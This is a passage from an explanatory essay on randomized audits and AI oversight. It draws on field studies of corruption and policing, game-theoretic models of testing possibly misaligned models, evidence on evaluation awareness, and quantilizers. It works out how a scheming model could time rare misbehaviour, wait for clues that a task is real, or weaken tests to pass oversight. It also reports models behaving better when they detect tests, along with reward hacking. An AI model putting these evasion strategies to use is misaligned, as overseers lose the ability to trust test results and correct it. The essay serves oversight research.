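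The same applies to the solver in the inspection game, which behaves well only when the audit rate is above 20%. An overseer that can check only 10% of answers won't deter the solver if it spreads its checks evenly. But if it announces that it will limit its checks to the most dangerous 49% of tasks, the audit rate on those tasks rises to just over 20%, and the solver behaves well on them. The solver still misbehaves on the rest, as it would have with evenly spread checks.

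### Rewards with unknown weights

Someone who knows how a score is calculated can work on whatever raises it with the least effort. The magazine *U.S. News* publishes the formula for its law school rankings, and some schools have cut their full-time enrollment to raise the median test score of their students. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines whether an employer can prevent this by hiding how much each part of a job counts.

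A programmer has 10 hours to divide between fixing bugs and writing documentation. An hour produces 1 point of bug fixes or 0.8 points of documentation. If each kind of work counts for half of the total, the programmer spends all 10 hours on bugs, for a score of 5. Suppose the employer instead tosses a coin after the work is done and scores only one of the two. A programmer who cares only about the average score still spends all 10 hours on bugs, because the average is the same as before.

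A risk-averse programmer behaves differently. If a score of x is worth √x to them, they choose the number of hours t on bugs that maximizes

½√t + ½√(0.8(10 − t)).

The best choice is t = 5.6, which leaves 4.4 hours for documentation. The programmer does both kinds of work to be protected whichever way the coin lands.

The employer could get the same balance without a coin flip by paying 1.25 times as much per point of documentation, but only if it knew which kind of work this programmer finds easier. Ederer and colleagues model the case where only the worker knows this, and prove that no menu of fixed pay rates can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks. A contract that pays extra for documentation, meant for people who find it hard, is even more attractive to those who find it easy. They would choose it and write only documentation.

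In the random scheme, the employer commits to a fair draw between two pay formulas. One pays a rate β for the first task and kβ for the second, with k between −1 and 1, and the other swaps the rates. A lower k gives the worker more reason to balance the tasks but exposes them to more risk, which the employer has to compensate them for. The scheme beats every menu of fixed rates when, for example, workers only slightly prefer one task to the other. A fixed contract does better if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, or if the employer has little need for balance.

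This idea depends on risk aversion, which is the main obstacle to using it for grading AI models. Reinforcement learning normally pushes a model toward whatever earns the highest average reward, so a coin toss between two scores has much the same effect as their average. Random weights would therefore do little to stop a model from putting all its effort into the easier part of a task.

But the people who design the training can build the risk aversion into the reward. If they reward each answer with ½√x + ½√y, where x and y are its scores on the two parts, a model that maximizes average reward will balance them just as the risk-averse programmer did. Ederer and colleagues note that a more complicated formula could also replace the random scheme for people at lower cost. They set it aside because workers would find it hard to understand, but a model in training doesn't need to understand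 the formula.

Random draws are more useful when scoring everything is impractical. Suppose a grader has 100 criteria but can apply only ten to each answer. If it always applies the same ten, the model will learn to meet those and neglect the others, even if nobody tells it which they are, because only those ten affect its reward. With a fresh draw for each answer, all 100 affect its average reward. Each then counts for only a tenth as much, but designers can compensate by multiplying the rewards by ten. Random draws also make the reward noisier, so the model may need more training. They don't help with a flaw that affects every criterion, such as a grader's tendency to give confident answers higher marks.

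### Certain audits in Java, random audits in Brazil

The best evidence on how audits change behavior comes from field experiments with people. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them before construction began that auditors would certainly come.

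To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. This difference of 8.5 percentage points is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. With smaller works such as culverts included, the difference is 9.1 points and is statistically significant.

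The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that also had an audit during construction did no better than the rest.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when villages knew they would be audited, probably because audits rarely led to punishment. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were problems such as missing receipts, which would not prove theft in court. They read out their findings at a public meeting, so a village head's main risk was embarrassment or losing an election. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in villages that were certain to be audited and whose head faced an election within two years. Project officials in audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine.

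Olken's experiment shows the effect of raising the audit rate, since the villages knew the audits were coming. Advance notice may have done little harm because a road preserves the evidence. A village that skimps on rock can't easily hide that later, whereas a restaurant can clean its kitchen the day before an inspection.

Brazil used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal funds. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary from the Brazilian university IDP, reports a sample of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so 292 were repeat audits. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used the lottery to compare municipalities already audited with those that had not been. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by 20%.

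That 8% is a share of existing corruption. Expressed the same way, the reduction in Olken's villages was about 30%, but the two studies measure different effects. All the Brazilian municipalities faced the same lottery, so comparing them leaves out any corruption the lottery deterred. The comparison captures only the effect of what officials learn from being audited and seeing what follows. Using a model of how politicians behave, Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of consequences other than losing votes.

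### Checkpoints that move

An experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan comes closer to testing unpredictability. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports on a campaign against drunk driving, studied across 223 police stations. Before the campaign, each police chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations always set up their checkpoint on the best road, on the same day of the week. Others moved it among the three roads on random days. Both groups ran one to three checkpoints a week. The remaining 76 stations were the control group.

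Moving checkpoints reduced night accidents by 35% and night deaths by 36%, although the figure for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were, because the more often the police set one up, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night. The number caught at moving checkpoints did not fall in this way.

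The moving checkpoints both covered more roads and were harder to predict. A published schedule covering all three roads would have separated the effects of coverage and unpredictability, but no station used one.

Banerjee and colleagues also fitted a model of how drivers learn and ran simulations with it to find the best way to use 20 checkpoints over 120 days. The results depend on what drivers already believe.

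| Drivers' beliefs at the start | Do police announce the campaign? | Best length | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct about police policy | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct about police policy | Yes | More than 22 days | 5% to 95% | 100% |

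Announcing that a campaign has begun helps in both cases, as long as drivers cannot rule out a checkpoint on any road. Drivers who know the policy are also easier to deter. Drivers in Rajasthan initially expected a crackdown to last only about three days, so the police had to continue it for a long time to convince them otherwise.

The 97% and 100% figures are probably too optimistic. They depend on a very imprecise estimate that drivers dislike checkpoints so much that even a tiny risk of meeting one would keep them off the road.

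### Surprise visits to hospitals

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, tested surprise more directly in 23 Danish public hospitals. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with inspectors and expected an inspection during the two days before it. Inspectors visited 11 hospitals on those days and the other 12 about three months early, without warning.

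The inspectors used 113 measures of quality and made about 16,000 ratings. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5% of ratings on announced visits and 96.0% on surprise visits. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the data suggest that a true difference of more than about 2.5 percentage points is unlikely.

However, hospitals had little reason to prepare for the announced visits, because the organizers had agreed to keep the results private and not let them affect accreditation, the official approval that Danish hospitals receive. Almost all the ratings were also good, so there was little for a surprise visit to reveal. The trial tested whether surprise helps inspectors find existing problems when little depends on the result. It could not show whether the prospect of surprise visits would make hospitals maintain higher standards all year, because the hospitals did not know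 that inspectors might come early.

### From people to models

Drivers in Rajasthan learned about the campaign by coming across checkpoints. A deployed language model usually keeps the same weights and may remember nothing from earlier conversations, so when one copy is caught, the others won't learn from it unless the developers retrain the model or tell it what happened. Brazilian officials behaved better after an audit, but a model would need one of these interventions to improve in the same way.

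A model may also know the audit policy before it starts work, because published descriptions of how developers monitor their systems can end up in the training data of later models. An overseer should therefore assume that the model knows the policy and rely on keeping each random draw secret. The Rajasthan simulations suggest that a well-known policy can deter very effectively if it leaves nothing entirely unchecked. But a policy with a gap, such as never checking work done on weekends, becomes more dangerous once it is in the training data.

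The people in these studies had jobs, savings and reputations to lose. If a model is caught, the main consequence is that developers may retrain or replace it, which usually affects every copy. A scheming model that wants its aims to survive might therefore be more cautious than a corrupt official, because one careless copy could ruin the plans of all the others.

Misbehavior can move to places the overseer doesn't check, as it did when Indonesian officials hired more relatives. If an overseer predictably checks whether a coding model's programs pass their tests, the model might start weakening the tests. The overseer can guard against this by randomizing what to look for as well as which outputs to check.

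Surprise probably matters more for models than it did for the Danish hospitals. A hospital needs weeks of staff time to prepare for an inspection, and much of what it fixes stays fixed for a while. A model can switch to good behavior for a single answer with almost no effort and go back to misbehaving in the next.

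## Tests that a model cannot tell from real use

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched the engine to a cleaner mode during them. The tests measured emissions correctly but did not show how much the cars polluted on the road. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use this case to explain what can go wrong when developers test an AI system before deploying it.

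A misaligned model that recognizes every test and cares only about real use has no reason to misbehave in a test. An aligned model behaves well too, so good behavior in any number of tests doesn't help the overseer tell the two apart. Tests can still show that a model has certain skills, but it may hide others. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. Tests become informative again when the model sometimes can't tell the difference.

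### A thousand tests for ten thousand tasks

In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant for 10,000 real tasks only if the assistant never writes insecure code in a test.

If a misaligned assistant had a 1% chance of sabotaging each task, its chance of a clean record over 1,000 tasks would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record would then be very strong evidence of alignment. But an assistant that reasons about its situation would misbehave less often to pass.

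Suppose it can't tell tests from real tasks and remembers nothing from one to the next. Like the absent-minded driver, it then has to use the same probability of misbehaving, p, every time. It gains 1 from each harmful act in real use and u from each real task that it does properly, and it gets 0 if the company doesn't deploy it. Its expected utility is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × [p + (1 − p)u].

The first factor is the chance of a clean record, which falls as p rises. The bracket is the average gain per real task, which grows. Setting the slope to zero gives the assistant's best rate,

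p = 1 − (1000/1001) × 1/(1 − u),

or zero if this is negative.

At u = 0, the assistant is indifferent between doing honest work and never being deployed. It misbehaves once in 1,001 cases, so it passes testing with probability (1000/1001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Testing therefore stops it about 63% of the time, and otherwise cuts its harmful acts over 10,000 tasks from 10,000 to about 10. But a clean record is now much weaker evidence of alignment, because it lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%.

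Small changes in u make a large difference.

| Value of an honest task (harmful act = 1) | Rate of misbehavior | Chance of passing | Harmful acts after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 0.002% | 109 |

The 37% is not a forecast, because it depends on preferences that nobody can measure precisely enough in a real model. An assistant that values an honest task only a thousandth as much as a harmful act never misbehaves, while one that dislikes honest work a hundredth as much as it likes causing harm almost never passes.

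The company can still limit the expected harm without knowing u. If we count models that fail the tests as causing no harm, the average number of harmful acts is 10,000 × p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is largest at p = 1/1001, where it is about 3.7. With 10,000 tests, the maximum would be about 0.37.

That limit holds only if evaluators recognize every harmful act. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can do some harm evaluators cannot distinguish from good work. In that case, the assistant never works honestly, and extra tests don't reduce this kind of harm. The calculation leaves out checks after deployment, such as random audits of real tasks, which could catch some of the ten harmful acts. It also assumes that the assistant can keep to a rate of about 1 in 1,000, and some frontier models do seem able to keep an action rare.

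### Screening and disciplining

Tests like these can catch misaligned models before deployment (*screening*) and can make the models that pass behave well most of the time (*disciplining*). *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) works out when an overseer should aim for each.

In their model there is a single real task. The overseer gains G if the AI does it well and loses 1 if the AI misbehaves. A misaligned AI gains R from misbehaving and loses 1 from doing the task well. Both get 0 if the overseer doesn't deploy it. The overseer would knowingly deploy a misaligned AI only if it behaved well with a probability above 1/(G + 1). The AI prefers deployment to nothing only if it can behave well with a probability below R/(R + 1). Both can gain when

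R/(R + 1) > 1/(G + 1), which is the same as R > 1/G.

Disciplining is the better aim in that case. Otherwise the overseer can do no better than to screen out every misaligned AI.

Suppose G = 1, R = 4, and there is a 60% chance the AI is misaligned. The overseer needs good behavior more than 50% of the time, and the AI will accept anything up to 80%, so disciplining is possible. If G were 0.1, the overseer would need 91%, which is more than the AI would accept, so only screening would make sense.

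The overseer can screen the AI by deploying it only if it behaves well in all N tests. A misaligned AI then does best to behave well with probability N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1) each time. This probability is 40% with one test. With ten tests it is 73%, but the chance of passing all ten is only 4%. With twenty it is 76%, and the chance of passing them all is 0.4%. Adding tests makes the AI behave well more often in each one, but it also makes the AI more likely to fail at least one, because its best probability of behaving well never exceeds 80%. As N grows, the overseer's average payoff approaches 0.4, the amount it would get by deploying only aligned AIs.

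To discipline AIs, the overseer runs very many tests and accepts any AI that behaves well in, say, 79% of them. A misaligned AI then behaves well slightly more often than that and almost always passes. As the cutoff approaches 80%, the overseer's payoff approaches 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.76. This is nearly twice the payoff from screening, but it requires deploying AIs whose test records show that they are misaligned. That makes sense only if one bad act does about as much harm as one good act does good, which isn't true of irreversible acts.

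Disciplining depends on the overseer committing to its cutoff. An AI that behaved well in only 70% of tests would miss the cutoff, but the overseer would still gain by deploying it, since deployment breaks even at 50%. An AI that expects to be deployed anyway will behave worse, until the overseer no longer gains from deploying it. In the example, two tests are enough for an equilibrium in which a misaligned AI behaves well half the time. The overseer deploys after two good results, and with probability 20% after a good result followed by a bad one. Its average payoff is 0.4, so without commitment it still gets the full value of screening but loses the extra value of disciplining.

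All this assumes that a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than do honest work. Chen and colleagues show that if it even slightly prefers honest work to not being deployed, enough tests make it behave well every time, with or without commitment. If a harmful act is worth 1,000 times as much to it as an honest one, 999 tests are enough. This is why the assistant in the first row of the table never misbehaved.

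### A random number of tests

An overseer can keep a model from remembering earlier tests by starting a fresh copy for each one. This may be impossible for an agent that needs its notes from earlier work. If the number of tests is fixed, a model that remembers them all can count them and wait until they are over, as it could with a fixed quota of audits.

Chen and colleagues show that the overseer can draw the number of tests at random and keep it secret. Suppose it picks a whole number from 0 to 9 with equal probability, runs that many tests, and deploys the model if it passes them all. The model knows how many tasks it has done, but each of the ten positions has a 10% chance of being the real task.

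With the same payoffs as before, a misaligned model that first misbehaves at position t has an expected utility of

[4 − (t − 1)]/10.

With ten positions, a model that first misbehaves at position t has a 10% chance of gaining 4 there. Each earlier position adds a 10% chance that it already did the real task honestly and lost 1. Its best choice is therefore t = 1, which means misbehaving immediately. The overseer catches it unless the first task was the real one, so the chance of detection is 90% with ten positions and 99% with a hundred.

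The overseer therefore has to deploy one model in ten without any test. If it always ran at least one test, the first task would be recognizable as a test, so the model would behave well on it and misbehave on the second. The first test would be wasted, and a model deployed at the second position would effectively be untested.

The overseer can also get better behavior from a model that remembers earlier positions by making later positions more likely to be real. If each position is slightly more than 1.25 times as likely as the one before, the model always does better by waiting, so it misbehaves only at the last position. With ten positions, the first has about a 3% chance of being the real task and the last about 22%. A misaligned model then always reaches deployment but behaves well there 78% of the time. The overseer's average payoff is 0.73, compared with 0.34 when all ten positions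 are equally likely.

Neither scheme works unless the overseer commits to following the draw. Suppose the overseer draws immediate deployment. In the scheme with equal chances, a misaligned model is certain to misbehave on its first task, so deploying now is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The overseer would rather run a test first. But a model that expects this will treat its first task as a test and behave well.

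The scheme with rising chances fails from the last position backward. At the tenth position the model knows the task is real, so it misbehaves if it is misaligned. The overseer learns nothing from its clean record up to then, because aligned and misaligned models would both have one. Deploying is again worth −0.2, so the overseer won't do it. The ninth position then becomes the last possible one, and the same reasoning rules out that position and each earlier one, back to the first.

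Even without commitment, tests seem able to help an overseer facing a model with full memory. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseer can never do better than if it ran no tests, but their argument assumes that a misaligned model has always behaved well before the last position, and it might sometimes misbehave earlier. In one equilibrium when only one test is possible, the overseer deploys immediately with probability 4/9 and otherwise tests first, while a misaligned model misbehaves on its first task with probability 2/3 and always on its second. The overseer's average payoff is then 0.2, compared with 0 if it deployed no models, and it rises toward 0.4 as more tests become possible. Commitment would still raise the best payoff, to about 0.33 with one test and 0.76 with many.

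### Clues that give real use away

Models will usually have some evidence about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that an overseer who can commit can still screen almost perfectly with enough tests, as long as every clue the model might see appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. A misaligned model gains from deployment only if it misbehaves after some clue. With enough tests, that clue will come up many times, and the model will almost certainly misbehave at least once.

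A clue that appears only in real use is much more damaging. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain a clue that no test could contain, and the coding assistant that is indifferent between honest work and no deployment always misbehaves when it sees one. The formula in Chen and colleagues' appendix gives these results for the assistant's best policy on all other tasks.

| Tests | Chance of passing, no clue | Harmful acts after passing, no clue | Chance of passing, 1% clue | Harmful acts after passing, 1% clue |
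|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 909 | 43% | 909 |
| 100 | 37% | 99 | 100% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10 | 100% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 | 100% | 100 |

With 99 or more tests, the assistant's best strategy is to behave perfectly until it sees the clue. Adding more tests then neither catches it nor reduces the harm. In general, this strategy becomes best once the clue's frequency in real use reaches 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of tests. A model that dislikes honest work has less reason to wait for the clue. With R = 4, screening still works if fewer than 20% of real tasks contain the clue.

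Clues that give away tests do less damage. Suppose the assistant recognizes 90% of the tests but never knows for certain that a task is real. When it sees no clue, it has more reason to think the task is real, so it misbehaves on about 1% of such tasks. With 1,000 tests, it has a 37% chance of passing them all, and it then commits about 100 harmful acts. That is roughly the result of running 100 tests with no clues, so the overseer can compensate by running ten times as many tests.

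### How well models recognize tests

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by *AUROC*, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Even the best model in that study did worse than a simple human baseline, according to the review *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

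These scores depend on how researchers ask. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Transcripts produced by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the most real to every model, so a collection of real transcripts from mixed sources can distort the comparison. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, but this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

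AUROC also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of clue. The score would be 0.5 + 0.78/2 = 0.89 whether 78% of tests contained a clue that never appeared in real use or 78% of real tasks contained a clue that never appeared in tests. In the first case, the overseer would need about four and a half times as many tests, but in the second, the indifferent assistant would pass any number of tests. The 1% clue in the table gives a score of only 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Overseers therefore need to know how often a model is certain that a task is real, which AUROC doesn't measure.

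Models are becoming more aware of when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, describes a training run in which the model's awareness rose even though his team removed the examples that showed awareness of being tested.

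### What models say and what they represent

Developers report some of the evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Li and colleagues note that, according to the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which the model said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests that used extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, on Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained that the model often recognized the scenarios, so it did not trust the results to represent the model's real behavior (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model for a similar reason.

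Overseers who only read a model's text miss much of its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from examining the model's internal activity during an audit. In 6.5% of the model's turns, internal signals suggested awareness of a test that its text did not mention, and about 29% of transcripts contained at least one such signal. The text mentioned a test in only 1.1% of turns.

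Anthropic found that awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that the system card hardly indicates whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. An overseer needs to know both to correct a test result.

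### Whether awareness changes behavior

Some experiments change a model's awareness of being tested and measure its behavior. When Anthropic suppressed one internal signal of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, misaligned behavior increased moderately, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Random changes to the model's internal activity had much smaller effects. Tests of the unaltered model had therefore probably made it look somewhat better behaved than it was.

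The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment. The task offered an obvious chance to cheat, and in some runs the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. If the result holds up more widely, a low cheating rate in recognizable tests would be weak evidence of how rarely Fable 5.2 cheats in real use.

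Other studies find little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's stated awareness of being tested has limited effect on its behavior.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and misleading it about the test's purpose made them substantially worse. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose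 wrong. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

A scheming model would not behave this way, because it would behave better in tests than in real use. The evidence so far suggests that many current models react to tests inconsistently and don't pursue a steady aim, as the game-theoretic models assume they do. That makes today's test results hard to interpret, though not worthless. The results for Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 are more worrying because both models behaved better when they were more aware of being tested.

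### Making tests and real use look alike

Developers can build tests from real materials. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for cheating, its transcripts then passed for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits may have measured cheating accurately enough.

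OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a test in which a new model continues real conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't do this because the conversations are private. It is also hard to prove that such tests are realistic enough. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that checking any measure of evaluation awareness requires data on how the model behaves in deployment, which is what the overseer was trying to predict.

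In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a commenter explains that models in real use sometimes suspect they are being tested, for example when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly. This suspicion helps the overseer, because a scheming model that is unsure whether a task is real has a reason to behave well.

*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes creating such doubt on purpose by making real use look more like a test. This would address the most damaging clue in Chen and colleagues' model, which makes an AI system certain that a task is real. Overseers could also add features of real use to some tests. If the 1% clue also appeared in 1% of tests, it would not help the assistant distinguish tests from real use, and 1,000 tests would again limit the indifferent assistant to about 10 harmful acts. Making real use look like a test is riskier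 than making tests look real, because the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved less safely in tests and might do the same in real tasks that resemble them.

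## Randomness that limits what an agent pursues

Randomizing is useful against attackers and scheming models because they react to what they expect. Two proposals in AI safety have an agent randomize even when nobody is trying to predict it. In the first, the agent picks its plan at random from a set of good plans, so that it rarely carries out an extreme one. In the second, developers train an agent to choose at random how long it runs, in the hope that it will then have no reason to resist shutdown.

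### Drawing from the best tenth

Designers usually score an AI system on something that only approximates what they want, and the highest-scoring plan may exploit the difference. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program trained on a boat-racing video game. The program got its best score by circling in one spot to collect the same bonus repeatedly, without finishing the race.

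Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015 to limit such behavior. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of probabilities over actions that its designers trust. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action at random from that part. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the top-scoring action.

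Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and h(a) ≥ 0 the harm it does. The quantilizer chooses each action in the top fraction with probability D(a)/q and never chooses the others. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is at most D(a)/q. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and so

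expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution, even if its designers don't know which actions are harmful.

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans with scores evenly spaced up to 100. The top-scoring plan does 1,000 units of harm and the others do none.

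| Fraction q | Plans in the draw | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.6 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.001 (maximizer) | 1 | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |

The maximizer always picks the harmful plan, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it 1% of the time and still gets most of the possible score. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds less than five points to the average score and makes the harm ten times as large.

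Quantilizing sacrifices more value when a few plans are far better than the rest. If the best plan were a harmless breakthrough worth a thousand times as much as any other, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it only 1% of the time. A quantilizer also can't choose a plan that is missing from the base distribution.

### Why a fixed choice has no such guarantee

The quantilizer is for designers who know only that plans drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average. They randomize to guard against the worst case, like the firm that tossed a coin to decide which of two technologies to bet on. If they knew how much harm each plan did, they could subtract it from the plan's score and take the best plan without randomizing.

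Suppose they instead used a fixed rule, such as always taking the 50th-best plan. That plan has a probability of 1/1,000 under the base distribution and could account for all of the harm, so the bound would rise from ten times the base level to a thousand times. Carey points out that a fixed choice has no bound when the range of actions is continuous, because each action has probability zero under the base distribution.

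Taylor proved that the quantilizer gives the best possible guarantee in this situation. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, a quantilizer gets the highest possible average score by giving the top action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next one, until the probability runs out. A rule that exceeds the limit for some action has a weaker guarantee, because all the harm might come from that action.

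A Bayesian who thinks each of the top 100 plans is equally likely to be the harmful one will consider the 50th-best plan just as safe as a random draw. But a random draw keeps the risk at 1% even if some of the plans are more likely to be harmful than others.

The agent also has to accept its first draw. If it draws 100 times from the top 100 plans and keeps the best result, it ends up with the harmful top plan 63% of the time. Secrecy is unnecessary because there is no opponent, so even a predictable random number generator will do, as long as its output is unrelated to which plans are harmful. If many copies of the agent share a seed, the expected harm stays the same, but a bad draw affects every copy at once.

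### Where the trusted actions come from

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, suggests basing the distribution on how likely a person is to take each action. A system asked to reduce cancer rates could score well by spreading another fatal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. If people would choose this plan one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most one time in 100,000.

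The bound is less reassuring when people often make harmful choices that score well. If 5% of human plans are harmful and all of them score in the top tenth, a quantilizer that samples from that tenth picks a harmful plan half the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to estimate its expected harm. It also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. An operator could be tempted to lower q because, at q = 0.01 in the table, the average score is slightly better and no harm occurs 90% of the time.

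Randomizing does not by itself stop an agent from seeking power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that many kinds of decision rule, including quantilizers, tend under most goals to favor actions that keep more outcomes within reach, such as staying switched on. A quantilizer will avoid power-seeking plans only if they are rare in its base distribution.

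The same applies to building other agents. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer will avoid this if building one is very unlikely under the base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

Training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a participant in a 2026 discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization. One rough substitute is to sample ten actions from the trusted base distribution and carry out the best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so its probability is at most ten times D(a), the same bound as for q = 0.1. The average score in the example would be about 91 instead of 95. This method still requires a program that can sample from the base distribution.

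### Many decisions in a row

Suppose the quantilizer with q = 0.1 faces a similar set of 1,000 plans every day. The chance that it picks a harmful plan at least once in 100 days is 63%, compared with about 10% for the base distribution. If each day's harm depends only on that day's choice, the expected total harm is still at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution.

The bound fails when harm comes from a combination of choices. For example, ten steps might be harmless alone but disastrous together, and a person might take each one time in ten. That person would take all ten about once in ten billion times. But if each step scores well, an agent that quantilizes separately at every step with q = 0.1 could take all ten with certainty.

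To avoid this, the agent could draw a whole sequence of steps from the best tenth of sequences. That restores the bound but loses most of the benefit. Suppose a job has 100 independent steps, and each step's score under the base distribution follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing each step raises the average total score by about 175 points over the base distribution. Drawing one whole sequence from the best tenth raises it by only about 17.5, because those sequences are, on average, only slightly better than the base distribution at each step.

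*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to a standard model of step-by-step decisions, assuming that harms are independent. The running time of its algorithm grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent whose reward signal is sometimes falsely high. The agent chooses at random among situations whose reward is above a threshold. The paper leaves open how to set this threshold, a problem much like choosing q.

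### Tests on three games

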